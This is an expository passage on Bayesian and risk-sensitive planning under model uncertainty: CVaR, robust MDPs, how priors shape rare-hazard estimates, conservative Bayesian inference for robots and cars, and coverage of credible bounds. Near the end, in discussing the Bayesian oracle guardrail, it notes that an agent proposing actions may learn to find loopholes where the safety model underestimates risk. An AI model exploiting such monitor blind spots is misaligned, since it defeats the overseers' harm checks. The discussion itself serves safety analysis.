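The proof starts from a small MDP with one action. Start leads to a state called Left with probability Z and to Right with probability 1 − Z. Left is worth X and Right is worth Y. All three quantities are uncertain and independent. Working backwards, the planner first replaces X and Y with ρ(X) and ρ(Y), so the Bellman equation requires

ρ(γ[ZX + (1 − Z)Y]) = ρ(γ[Zρ(X) + (1 − Z)ρ(Y)])

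Setting Z to known values turns this into two simpler requirements. Multiplying all the results by a positive constant must multiply ρ by the same constant, and the ρ of a sum of independent quantities must equal the sum of their ρ's.

CVaR fails the requirement about sums. Suppose X and Y are uniform between 0 and 1, Left and Right are equally likely, and there is no discounting. The worst half of each distribution has a mean of 1/4, so the step-by-step value is also 1/4. But the value of Start is the average of X and Y, and the worst half of its distribution has a mean of 1/3. The step-by-step calculation is too cautious because it assumes that Left and Right are both bad at once.

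The entropic risk measure, (1/β) ln E[e^(βX)], penalizes risk when β is negative. It passes the test for sums but fails the one for multiplication. With β = −1, a quantity that is uniform between 0 and 2 has a value of 0.839. If the planner halves the quantity first, its value is 0.459, which is more than half of 0.839, because the measure penalizes risk proportionally less when the stakes are smaller. Both discounting and transition probabilities shrink the stakes. The entropic measure allows step-by-step planning for risk in the outcomes when the transition probabilities are known and there is no discounting. With uncertain models it fails even without discounting, because a state reached half the time adds only half its value to the expected reward.

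The rest of the proof uses a 2024 theorem by Mu and others, which shows that any monotone measure with the additive property is a weighted mixture of entropic measures. These range from the worst case (β = −∞) through the average (β = 0) to the best case (β = +∞). Rescaling the results changes every β except these three, so only these three can have any weight. A condition on products of independent quantities then rules out combining them, so a planner cannot use a mixture such as half the average plus half the worst case. Finally, the example with Start and End rules out the average for static models.

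Left and Right are different states, and the run never returns to either, so handling CVaR one step at a time also fails under resampling. For the average, the stepwise method fails only when a run reuses a fixed row of transition probabilities. The robot example shows how the average and a quantile differ. The table gives the robot's chance of at least one fall in ten steps, using the posterior from 20 safe trials.

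| Ten steps on | Exact mean | Step-by-step mean | Exact 95% bound | Step-by-step 95% bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ledge with a fixed fall probability | 0.313 | 0.359 | 0.744 | 0.744 |
| Ten separate ledges, or one that changes at every step | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.510 | 0.744 |

The step-by-step bound uses a fall probability of 0.127 at every step. The bound is exact for one fixed ledge, where only one number is unknown, but far too cautious for separate ledges. The theorem rules out a method that is exact in every model, but a step-by-step quantile can still be exact in a particular model.

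### Distributionally robust planning

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, keep step-by-step planning but no longer require the planner to specify a single posterior. Instead, the planner specifies nested sets of possible values for the unknown probabilities and assigns a probability to each set. The planner then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected total reward across all distributions consistent with those assignments.

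Suppose the planner says only that the robot's fall probability is at most 0.031 with probability 1/2, at most 0.127 with probability 0.95, and at most 1 for certain. The least favourable distribution puts as much weight as possible at the top of each range, so the expected fall probability is

0.5 · 0.031 + 0.45 · 0.127 + 0.05 · 1 = 0.123

This value lies between the posterior mean of 0.043 and the absolute worst case of 1. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) similarly places the nested-set approach between the Bayesian and robust approaches, because the nested-set approach uses prior information without a Bayesian interpretation.

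Xu and Mannor show that the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP with a single ambiguity set, which a planner can solve in polynomial time under mild conditions. For the robot, that set would allow fall probabilities up to 0.123. Later work allows other kinds of information. *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) permits disjoint sets as well as nested ones. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (Haskell, 2018) uses sets that can limit moments, such as the mean, and the statistical distance between distributions.

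Using a single set means treating each visit as a new draw. With a fall probability of 0.123 at every step, the risk of falling over ten steps on one ledge is 0.730. If the ledge's fall probability were instead drawn once from the least favourable distribution and kept for all ten steps, the risk would be 0.520. The method removes the need for an exact posterior, but it doesn't solve the problem of repeated visits.

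### Ways around the theorem

The theorem applies to methods that store one value for each original state. Benyamine and colleagues suggest three alternatives.

A planner can add information to the state, as in the visit-count example. For risk in the outcomes of a known model, dynamic programming can handle CVaR if the state includes the total reward so far, and VaR if it includes the current risk level. Adding the risk level also works for evaluating a fixed policy by its CVaR, but not for finding the policy with the best CVaR. Benyamine and colleagues think a similar approach may be possible for uncertain models, but they don't prove it.

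Another option is to optimise the criterion directly, as Wang, Lin and Zhou do for CVaR. Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues (2021) also do this in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*, seeking one policy that accounts for performance in each of several candidate models. This approach keeps the intended criterion, but there may be no quick way to find the best policy. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) constructs problems in which finding the best policy is NP-hard even among policies that ignore the history. If these policies can randomise, the objective also has local optima that are not global optima.

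Linking the rows to avoid excessive caution makes planning hard too. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) limits how many states can have unfavourable parameters in the same model. This would rule out a worst case in which all ten ledges are weak. But if the opponent fixes the parameters in advance, the problem is NP-hard even when the possible parameters in each state form a line segment.

The remaining option is a nested criterion, which applies the risk measure again at every step, as Bayesian risk MDPs do. Nested criteria are quick to compute, and for CVaR the usual iteration always converges. However, the result is not the CVaR of the total cost, and the planner cannot tell this from the calculation. Rigter gives an example with outcome risk in which a run has two transitions, each equally likely to be A or B. The costliest half of the runs cost 2 or 4, with an average of 3. The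 nested criterion assumes the worst half of the transitions at each step, so it assumes A twice and gives a cost of 4.

The nested figure of 4 is a valid measure of caution, but it is hard to explain to whoever must approve the plan, because "the average cost in the worst half of cases" describes the 3, not the 4. Nested values can also depend on the order in which rewards arrive, so two policies with the same distribution of total reward may get different ratings. A planner who uses a nested criterion should evaluate the finished policy separately by sampling whole models.

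### When each model is appropriate

If the ambiguity set has independent rows and the policy depends only on the current state, static and resampled models give the same worst case, so a planner who uses the worst case doesn't have to choose between them. An opponent who picks the worst row for a state gains nothing by changing it on later visits. *Robust Dynamic Programming* warns that letting the opponent choose afresh on each visit is not always appropriate, especially over an infinite horizon, but finds that the effects are not serious if the planner uses only policies that depend on the current state alone.

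Benyamine and colleagues prove, however, that whenever their Bellman equations hold, some policy that ignores the history does at least as well as any that uses it. For a static worst case, this means that nothing the robot learns during the run can improve its guaranteed result. A planner who expects early steps to reveal which ledge is safe would lose the benefit of that information by planning only for the worst case.

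For averages and quantiles, it matters whether the uncertain probabilities are drawn once per run or redrawn at every step. Lecture slides from PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic models, describe this as a modelling decision that may depend on the timing of events and also affects how hard the problem is to solve. A static model, which draws them once, fits a property that lasts longer than the run, such as the strength of one ledge or the average effect of a drug in a given group of patients. In the tuberculosis study, the same uncertain monthly probabilities apply for 20 years, so redrawing them every month would let the errors largely cancel out and make the total cost look more certain than it is.

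Resampling the model at every step suits a robot that meets a different ledge each time, if the planner knows the distribution of ledge strengths. The Beta(1,22) posterior is not that distribution. It describes what remains unknown about one ledge after 20 trials, and strengths may vary much more or much less from ledge to ledge than this posterior suggests. If the planner has to learn the distribution from a few examples, the distribution is itself fixed but unknown, so each new ledge gives some information about the next.

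Many real conditions fall between the two. Rain might make the ledge slippery for an hour, longer than one step but shorter than the robot's working life. In a static model, the bad footing would be permanent, while in a resampled one the ledge could dry out and get wet again between steps. If the robot can detect rain, the planner can add the weather to the state and learn separate transition probabilities for wet and dry conditions.

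## How much the prior decides when harm has rarely or never been observed

Averages, risk limits and bad quantiles all depend on the posterior, and the posterior depends most on the prior for outcomes that have never happened. Let a be the sum of the prior parameters for the unsafe next states and s the sum for all next states. After n trials without harm, the expected hazard (the average probability that the next step enters an unsafe state) is

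a / (s + n)

This formula depends on the trials only through their number. More trials lower the planner's initial estimate of the hazard, but if that estimate was wrong, only a harmful event or a very long safe record will correct it.

### Two priors, the same 100 visits

Suppose a model has 400 states, 10 of them unsafe. The planner has tried one action in one state 100 times, and it led to the same safe state every time. With a prior parameter of 1 for each state, a is 10 and s is 400, so the expected hazard is 10/500, or 0.020. If the planner instead spreads a total weight of 1 evenly over the states, a is 0.025 and s is 1, so the expected hazard is 0.025/101, or 0.00025. That is 81 times lower, although both priors give the same expected hazard of 0.025 before any trials.

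A parameter of 1 per state is equivalent to 400 imaginary transitions, 10 of them harmful, even though it looks neutral. The resulting prior for the hazard is Beta(10,390), so before anyone has tried the action, the hazard has a 95% probability of being between about 0.012 and 0.042. A total weight of 1 across all states implies that a few next states receive most of the probability, but not which ones.

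The 100 visits provide some evidence about which prior is more realistic. The prior probability that all 100 lead to the same state is about 1% with a total weight of 1, and less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁴ with a weight of 1 per state, so the planner has good reason to reject the heavier prior for this row. But the visits provide no evidence about how to divide the remaining probability between unvisited safe states and unvisited unsafe ones. Both priors divide it by counting states, so the result depends on how someone divided the map into states. If an engineer split each unsafe state into four smaller ones, both hazard estimates would nearly quadruple.

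### What the common priors assume

The table applies several priors to the same 100 visits.

| Prior | Assumption | Expected hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform over states | Parameter 1 for each of 400 states | 0.020 |
| Jeffreys over states | Parameter 1/2 for each of 400 states | 0.017 |
| Uniform over "safe" and "unsafe" | Beta(1,1) for the hazard | 0.0098 |
| Jeffreys over "safe" and "unsafe" | Beta(1/2,1/2) for the hazard | 0.0050 |
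| Known successors only | Five possible next states, one unsafe, parameter 1 each | 0.0095 |
| Expert counts | A hazard of 1 in 1,000, trusted as much as 50 trials | 0.00033 |
| Light total weight | Weight 1 spread over 400 states | 0.00025 |
| Sparse | Few next states are possible, but nobody knows which | 0.0000025 |

Statisticians often choose the Jeffreys prior because the rule behind it gives equivalent results whether the unknown quantity is expressed as a probability or on another scale, such as odds. Like the uniform prior, it depends on how many outcomes the model lists.

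A planner who knows which next states are physically possible can assign the others zero probability. This is reasonable for a robot that can only move to a neighbouring cell, but excluding every unsafe state fixes the estimated probability of harm at zero. The method in *Using Vocabulary Knowledge in Bayesian Multinomial Estimation* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2001) can work with weaker knowledge, a few candidate lists of possible outcomes that need only be approximately right.

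The sparse prior comes from *Efficient Bayesian parameter estimation in large discrete domains* (Friedman and Singer, 1999). The prior gives every possible list of next states some probability, puts a Dirichlet distribution on each list, and averages over the lists. The figure in the table assumes that each list size is half as probable as the size one smaller, and that the Dirichlet on each list is flat. After 100 identical transitions, the posterior probability that no other next state is possible is 99%. The unvisited states together have a probability of about 0.0001, and the unsafe ones get 10/399 of that. Making all list sizes from 1 to 400 equally probable would only double the hazard estimate.

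Friedman and Singer suggest estimating MDP transitions as one use of their method, but they tested it on text, predicting each character in a file from the one before it, with about 170 megabytes for training and 35 for testing. Their method had the best overall score by a small margin. When the next character had never followed the preceding one in training, however, the method gave it a typical probability of about 1 in 3,900, compared with 1 in 142 for a simpler method. They acknowledge that their approach tends to "sacrifice" such events to predict common ones better. This is a sensible trade for compressing text, but in planning it would tend to give too little probability to harms that have not yet been observed, such as a robot's first fall.

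### Borrowing evidence from other states and earlier systems

A hierarchical prior treats the rows as draws from an uncertain common distribution, and can therefore represent the belief that two ledges are similar but not identical. Suppose the planner thinks the ledges in an area are equally likely to be generally good, with fall probabilities drawn from Beta(1,99), or generally poor, with fall probabilities drawn from Beta(1,2). The average fall probability on any ledge is then 0.172. After 20 safe trials on one ledge, the probability that the area is good rises to 90%, and the average fall probability on an untested ledge drops to 0.042. With independent flat Dirichlet rows, the untested ledge's average would be 1/3 both before and after the trials.

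The drawback is that one unusually dangerous ledge will look safe if its neighbours are safe. The size of this error depends on how much variation the planner allows between ledges, and that variation is hard to estimate from a record without falls.

Records from an earlier robot raise the same problem. *Optimising Learning with Transferable Prior Information* (Sunmola, 2012) uses power priors, which multiply the old counts by a precision parameter. At a precision of 0.1, 1,000 safe steps by an earlier robot would count as 100. Sunmola sets the parameter by asking users for constraints on the new transition probabilities, then checking how well the old data match imaginary data drawn from those constraints. Using the old data, the constraints or both improved learning in grid worlds and a maintenance task. These results show that such priors can speed up learning, but they don't show that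 the priors give accurate estimates of rare hazards.

### How many safe trials would be enough?

Suppose an operator requires 95% posterior probability that the hazard is below 0.0001. If the prior for the hazard is Beta(1,b), the posterior after n harmless trials is Beta(1,b + n), and the probability that the hazard exceeds 0.0001 is 0.9999^(b+n). For this to be at most 0.05,

b + n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999

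so b + n must be at least 29,956. A flat Beta(1,1) prior therefore requires 29,955 harmless trials. At one a minute, that would take nearly three weeks without a break, for a single state and action.

A robot with a true hazard of 0.00005, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing this test by completing 29,955 trials without harm. After one harmful event, the requirement rises to about 47,400 trials.

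Because b and n add together, a larger b reduces the required testing one for one.

| Prior for the hazard | Harmless trials needed |
| --- | --- |
| Beta(10,390), from weight 1 on each of 400 states | About 157,000 |
| Beta(1,1), flat | 29,955 |
| Beta(1/2,1/2), Jeffreys | About 19,200 |
| Beta(1,20000) | 9,956 |
| Beta(0.025,0.975), from a total weight of 1 | About 800 |
| Beta(1,29956) | 0 |

The last planner has met the requirement before running a trial. This may be justified if the number comes from 30,000 comparable trials, but the formula gives the same result if someone made the number up. A large b is at least easy to notice, whereas a total weight of 1 looks modest even though that prior starts with a 79% probability that the hazard is below 0.0001. Most draws from it give the unsafe states almost no probability.

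### Conservative Bayesian inference

In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor makes only a few statements about the hazard, each of which must be supported by evidence. The method then finds the least favourable posterior result across all priors consistent with those statements. The imprecise Dirichlet model also uses many priors, but they are all Dirichlet distributions, whereas CBI allows priors of any shape.

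Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. They treated each mile as an independent trial with a constant probability of a fatality. Suppose an assessor has prior confidence θ that this probability is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most p, a less demanding bound. If there are no fatalities in n miles, the worst prior places probability θ at ε and the rest just above p. A smaller value for the good case would make the safe record more likely if the car is good, and a larger value for the bad case would make it less likely if the car is bad, so both would raise the assessor's confidence. The lowest posterior confidence in p is therefore

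θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. An earlier RAND Corporation study, which used no prior, found that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the manufacturer aimed for a car 100 times safer than a human driver. CBI requires 69 million miles if the prior confidence that the manufacturer succeeded is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%.

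The same statements would help with the hazard limit of 0.0001. An assessor who can defend 90% confidence in a hazard of at most one in a million needs about 7,500 harmless trials instead of 29,955. With 10% confidence, the assessor needs about 52,000, and the number equals 29,955 when confidence is close to 50%. CBI is therefore conservative only relative to the assessor's statements, and the reduction to 7,500 trials is justified only if the 90% confidence is.

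*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to writing safety arguments, notes that conservative Bayesian inference could reduce testing to a feasible level if there is already fairly high confidence in a vehicle's reliability, but that the tests must use the same version of the software. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more testing an update needs after 69 million fatality-free miles with the earlier version. An assessor who is certain that the update is no less safe needs no more testing. With 99% confidence, the assessor needs about 19 million further miles, and with 80%, about 170 million.

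### After a failure

To show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is at most 4.12 per billion miles, given one fatality, a car needs 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior, 0.95 billion with a Jeffreys prior and 3.88 billion with CBI at 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. Without a fatality, the worst prior puts 90% probability on the engineering goal, but with one it puts that 90% on this floor. A fatality is then almost impossible if the car is good, so even one is strong evidence that the car is bad. Lowering the floor to 10⁻¹⁶ would add more than half a billion miles to the CBI requirement, though no vehicle could demonstrate either rate.

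Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find a related effect with three outcomes, using the example of a safety monitor that can be right, raise a false alarm or miss a danger. With a Dirichlet prior, the aggregation property makes the posterior for the total failure probability depend only on the total number of failures. With CBI, the type of failure also matters. If the assessor sets a floor only for the total failure probability, the worst prior can give good software zero probability of making one of the two types of error. One error of that type then rules out good software, and no amount of further testing restores confidence.

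Setting a floor of 10⁻¹⁵ for each type avoids this, but recovery is still slow. After about 9 × 10¹¹ correct classifications and one failure, the monitor needs about 10¹³ more correct classifications to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who records the failure without its type would require about a thousandth as many. The more detailed calculation is more cautious here, so discarding detail to simplify the analysis may make an assessor overconfident.

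Which prior is worst depends on the measure being calculated. Take the assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the hazard is at most one in a million and then observes 30,000 harmless trials. The prior that minimises confidence in the 0.0001 limit gives an expected hazard of 1.6 in a million, but another prior consistent with the same initial confidence gives 2.3 in a million. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a worst-case prior for a different measure always errs on the side of optimism.

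### Underwater robots

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) combines CBI with Dirichlet priors in a model of an underwater robot that searches for a valve and turns it. Zhao and colleagues used sets of Dirichlet priors for ordinary transitions, such as losing visibility in muddy water. They considered any standard family of priors questionable for catastrophic failures, because such families are convenient when there are enough data to outweigh them, and here there were no data.

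For these failures, the assessor states only a confidence θ that catastrophe is impossible from a given unsafe state. After n transitions from that state without a catastrophe, the expected probability of one is at most

[(1 − θ)/θ] · [1/(n + 1)] · [n/(n + 1)]ⁿ

In a simulation of 49 missions with θ = 0.9, the estimate was 0.000032 and the true value was 0.00001. By the formula, this estimate corresponds to roughly 1,300 safe transitions, for which a flat Beta(1,1) prior would have given about 0.0008. The lower estimate relied on 90% prior confidence that catastrophe was impossible, although it was possible in the simulation. With 50% confidence, the bound would have been nine times as high.

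A later version replaces Dirichlet distributions with other priors. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) models events in continuous time, so the unknowns are rates rather than probabilities that sum to 1. It uses sets of gamma priors for regular events and partial statements of prior belief for one-off events. For damage during the cleaning of wind-turbine mooring chains, the assessor gives about 88% confidence to a rate below roughly 10⁻⁸ and about 10% to a rate between that and roughly 10⁻⁷. In a simulated mission, the robot rechecked its options after each failed attempt to clean a chain. The number of plans that met its safety and energy requirements fell from eight to seven and then to five, and the robot succeeded on the third attempt. The mission shows that the method can run during operation, but it does not test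 whether the assessor's confidence in a low damage rate was right.

### Engineering knowledge or wishful thinking?

Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, defend priors that express real knowledge. They point out that different "noninformative" priors can give conflicting advice when an event has never occurred. They add that using such priors with 95% upper bounds to be conservative may backfire.

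Suppose the robot can either step along the ledge or wait for a crane that drops 1% of robots. Engineers have measured the ledge's strength and the robot's grip, and estimate the fall probability at 1 in 1,000, with as much confidence as 200 trials would give them. After 20 safe trials, the expected fall probability is 0.2/220, or 0.0009. The flat prior gives 0.043, so a planner who uses it will choose the crane. If the engineers are right, this apparent caution makes losing the robot ten times as likely, because overestimating the ledge's risk leads the planner to a more dangerous alternative.

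Critics reply that an engineer who has some evidence about a hazard rarely has enough to justify a complete distribution. Zhao and colleagues argue that forcing someone to supply one adds assumptions, which can lead to "dangerously unsound reasoning" when few or no failures have been observed. Evidence might also be counted twice if the engineers watched the 20 trials before giving their estimate.

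CBI removes the invented detail, but its worst prior depends on the test results, so nobody could have held it beforehand except by coincidence. Salako and Muhammad reply that the assessor need not believe the worst prior, as long as someone with the same evidence could have. This standard is reasonable for approving a dangerous system but poor for choosing between two risky options, where the planner needs a realistic estimate of each.

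Whether a particular prior is knowledge or assumption is partly an empirical matter, and a sensitivity analysis can help to settle it. For the robot, the planner could proceed as follows:

1. Write the prior as a mean fall probability m and a weight s, and list the evidence for each. Leave out anything learned from the trials themselves.
2. Find the priors at which the decision changes. If the expected fall probability may be at most 0.01, then after 20 safe trials the robot may step only if s(m − 0.01) is at most 0.2.
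3. Repeat the calculation without the trials, and then without each piece of engineering evidence.
4. Vary the structure too, including the list of possible outcomes, the links between rows and the assumption that trials are independent.
5. Check the same engineers' forecasts for events that do occur.

In step 2, any prior with a mean of 0.01 or less passes without any trials, while the flat prior fails. The 20 trials change the decision only for a narrow range of priors, such as one with a mean of 0.02 and a weight of up to 20. The case for stepping therefore rests on the engineers' measurements, and a reviewer should examine those rather than the safe record. After 2,000 safe trials, the flat prior passes easily and a prior with a mean of 0.02 passes at any weight up to 2,000, so the case rests mainly on testing.

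Step 5 can reveal overconfidence before the robot falls. Suppose the engineers also predicted, again with a weight of 200, that the robot would stay in place on 1% of steps. It stayed in place on three of 20 trials, but under their prediction the chance of three or more was only about 1 in 400. The engineers may still be right about falls, but the planner would have good reason to reduce the weight on their fall estimate or ask for a more direct measurement of the ledge.

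## What a posterior probability of safety does and does not guarantee

After 20 safe trials, the robot's posterior gives a 95% probability that its fall probability is below 0.127. If the robot works on many ledges whose fall probabilities follow the planner's prior, and the planner computes a new bound for each, the bounds will be correct 95% of the time. The rate need not be 95% if the planner repeats the 20 trials on a single ledge with a fixed fall probability.

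A bound's coverage is the share of repeated datasets in which it lies above the true fall probability. A credible bound has the stated coverage only on average over the prior, while a confidence bound must have it for every fixed fall probability, including those to which the prior assigns low probability.

### Coverage after 20 trials

The flat Dirichlet(1,1,1) prior gives the fall probability a Beta(1,2) marginal, and after k falls in 20 trials the posterior is Beta(1 + k, 22 − k). The 95% upper bound on the fall probability is 0.127 with no falls and 0.198 with one. If the true fall probability is 0.13, the bound is too low only when the robot never falls, which happens with probability 0.87^20, or 6.2%. The bound therefore covers the true value 93.8% of the time, close to the stated 95%.

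Suppose the planner had started from a Beta(1,99) prior, with mean 0.01, and the true fall probability was 0.05. Its 95% upper bound would be 0.025 after zero falls, 0.039 after one and 0.052 after two, so the bound would be above the true probability only if the robot fell at least twice. That happens in about 26% of datasets. In the rest, the planner would report 95% confidence in a bound that is too low.

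| True fall probability | Coverage with prior Beta(1,2) | Coverage with prior Beta(1,99) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 46% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 26% |
| 0.13 | 93.8% | Under 0.1% |

Each method's coverage, averaged over its own prior, is still exactly 95%. Beta(1,99) puts only 0.6% of its probability on fall probabilities above 0.05, so poor coverage there hardly affects the average. A simulation in *Comparing Bayesian and frequentist estimates* found that credible intervals missed at exactly the stated rate for every sample size, but it drew the true values from the same uniform prior that the analysis used.

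The exact binomial confidence bound equals the credible bound from a Beta(1,0) prior, a limiting case that is not a proper distribution. Using Beta(1,2) is therefore equivalent to adding two safe trials to the robot's record, which lowers the bound from 0.139 to 0.127, while using Beta(1,99) is equivalent to adding 99.

### The decision-maker and the certifier

A Bayesian can reply that the planner has one ledge and one dataset, and needs to know how dangerous this ledge is given these results, so datasets that never occurred are irrelevant. *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014) gives this as the reason coverage doesn't matter in a purely Bayesian approach. Fraser (2011), in *Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?*, objects that a Bayesian interval can be right at a rate quite different from the one claimed, which makes it unreliable. *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior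 just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"* (2012) counters that a credible interval is correct for the posterior it comes from and was never meant to be right at a guaranteed rate.

A certifier approves systems from many manufacturers. Each manufacturer has an incentive to choose an optimistic prior, and the certifier often cannot check it. A confidence bound limits how often the certifier is wrong about any given system, whatever prior the manufacturer chose.

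However, that limit does not determine what share of the approved systems are dangerous. Suppose manufacturers submit 100 robots, of which 95 are dangerous, with a 0.15 probability of falling in each trial, and five never fall. The certifier approves any robot that completes 20 trials safely. A dangerous robot passes only 3.9% of the time, but on average 3.7 of them pass along with the five safe ones, so about 42% of the approved robots are dangerous. To calculate that share, the certifier needs a prior for how common dangerous robots are among those submitted.

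The certifier therefore has reason to ask for both calculations. In *Rejoinder*, Gelman (2008) describes Bayesian statistics as making probability statements and frequentist statistics as evaluating them. He says Bayesians can feel free, or even obliged, to check the frequency properties of their procedures.

### When large samples bring the bounds together

With enough data, credible and confidence bounds nearly agree. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the observed frequency, with the same spread as the sampling error in that frequency. The theorem requires a correct model with a fixed number of unknowns, a true probability strictly between 0 and 1, and a prior with positive density around it.

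In the Beta(1,99) example with a true fall probability of 0.05, coverage rises from 26% after 20 trials to 67% after 200, 88% after 2,000 and over 93% after 20,000. Coverage depends more on the number of falls than on the number of trials, so if the true fall probability were 1 in 20,000 and the prior were too optimistic by the same factor, coverage would reach 67% only after 200,000 trials. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that credible intervals typically have only asymptotic coverage guarantees, which are of little help to a planner who has seen no falls.

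### A narrow posterior in a wrong model

More data cannot correct a model that leaves out something important. Suppose the robot never falls on dry days and falls with probability 0.2 per step on wet days. Half the days are wet, and the model ignores the weather. After 100 days of 100 steps each, the robot has fallen about 1,000 times, so the posterior mean is about 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The posterior probability that the fall probability exceeds 0.15 is practically zero, although the true fall probability on wet days is 0.2.

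For one step on a random day, 0.10 is the correct probability of a fall. For ten steps on the same day, the model predicts a 65% chance of at least one fall, but the correct figure is 45% averaged over all days and 89% on a wet day. In a rainy month, the robot will fall twice as often as the model predicts.

If the true theory is not among those considered, the posterior may never settle. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that can be put in terms of coins. Suppose a coin is fair, but a planner considers only two theories, that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the 60% theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. If the theories start out equally likely, the planner is 98% sure of the 60% theory once heads are ahead by ten. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of about 100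 either way is typical, so the planner will usually be almost certain of a false theory. If the tosses continue forever, it will switch between the two theories infinitely often.

### Missing outcomes, changing systems and untried actions

The model assigns probability zero to outcomes missing from its list of next states, but the planner can add a catch-all outcome. With a prior parameter of 1 for "anything else", the robot's posterior becomes Dirichlet(18,4,1,1), which gives a 1 in 24 chance that the next step ends in something unlisted. However, the harm assigned to an unlisted outcome is still a guess.

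A long record makes the posterior slow to adjust when the system changes. Suppose the robot has fallen ten times in 10,000 steps, and worn motors then raise its fall probability from 0.001 to 0.05. After another 100 steps with five falls, the posterior mean is still below 0.002. If the planner had multiplied all earlier counts by 0.99 before each update, the mean would have risen to about 0.04. But with this discounting, the record would never count for more than 100 trials, so the 95% bound could not drop below 0.029 however long the robot went without falling.

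An opponent can also change the probabilities on purpose. If a rival greases the ledge whenever the robot carries something valuable, thousands of ordinary trials do not limit the risk on those trips. Even without an opponent, the agent that proposes actions can cause a similar problem, because a search for actions with low estimated risk tends to find those whose risk the model underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list among their open problems the possibility that an agent learns to find such loopholes.

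Safety estimates for untried actions are especially sensitive to the prior. Rigter describes how a policy learned from a fixed dataset can exploit inaccurate parts of the model that the data do not cover. If the robot has never jumped, a flat prior gives an average fall probability of 1/3, which would count against jumping. With a Beta(1,99) prior the average is 1/100, and a planner that compared this with 1/23 for a step would choose to jump without any evidence that jumping is safe.

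### From one row to a whole policy

If ten ledges have independent posteriors, the probability that every fall probability lies below its own 95% credible bound is 0.95^10, or 60%. Sampling whole models avoids this problem, but the resulting bound of 0.510 for one step on each ledge is valid only if the posteriors are independent. If all ten ledges share one unknown fall probability, perhaps because falls depend on the robot's grip, the bound rises to 0.744. Each ledge can still have the same beta marginal as before, so tests of one row at a time cannot distinguish the two cases.

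Repeated checking affects credible and confidence statements differently. Suppose a planner with the flat Dirichlet prior checks the posterior after every trial and approves the ledge as soon as there is a 95% probability that its fall probability is below 0.1. It can approve the ledge after 27 safe trials at the earliest. If the ledges' transition probabilities follow the prior, at least 95% of the ledges the planner approves will meet the limit, however often it checks, because each had a posterior probability of at least 95% of meeting it at approval.

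For a ledge with a fixed fall probability of 0.11, the chance of a wrong approval at trial 27 is 4.3%. A robot that has fallen once can still pass at trial 44, and one that has fallen twice can pass at trial 59, which raises the total chance of a wrong approval to 6.3% and then 7.6%. If the fall probability is exactly 0.1, a planner that never stops checking is certain to eventually declare it below 0.1. Confidence sequences prevent this by using wider bounds.

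Exploration that depends on earlier results also biases simple frequency estimates. Suppose the robot tries a new move at most twice and gives it up after a fall. If the true fall probability is 0.1, the recorded frequency of falls averages 0.145, because a fall on the first try fixes the recorded frequency at 1, with no second try to lower it. A confidence bound has to account for how the robot chose its trials.

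The posterior needs no correction if the choice of which trials to run depended only on recorded results. But if an operator skipped trials on a ledge whenever it looked wet and did not record why, the posterior would overestimate safety on wet days.

### The Bayesian oracle proposal

Bengio and colleagues use a posterior to bound the probability of harm for a fixed true system. They want a guardrail for AI systems that blocks any action for which this bound is too high. They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which, so the committee's highest forecast of harm is a safe upper bound. When the theories are not equally plausible, the posterior determines which ones the bound must cover.

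The method requires the exact posterior over a finite or countable list of theories that includes the true one and assigns it a prior weight w above zero. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the true theory eventually has the highest posterior probability. From then on, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm predicts at least as much harm as the true theory, because a rival with a lower posterior probability can have the highest product only by predicting more harm. But the planner cannot determine from this result when the true theory has reached the highest posterior probability.

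A second result allows the observations to depend on one another and on the agent's choices. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the posterior probability of the true theory ever drops below δw is at most δ. The planner therefore does the following:

1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
2. Keep each theory whose posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all theories ranked above it, with α smaller than δw.
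3. Use the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this figure is never below the true probability of harm, at any time or in any situation.

A Dirichlet prior does not meet the assumptions directly, because it gives zero weight to every exact row of probabilities. Suppose the planner instead lists 100 possible fall probabilities, from 0.005 to 0.995 in steps of 0.01, and gives each a weight of 0.01. For δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.0005. After 20 safe trials, the highest fall probability that remains is 0.255. This bound is about twice the credible bound of 0.127 and close to the 0.261 from the confidence sequence, which relies on the same inequality. The wider bound is valid for every fall probability on the list, however often the planner checks it.

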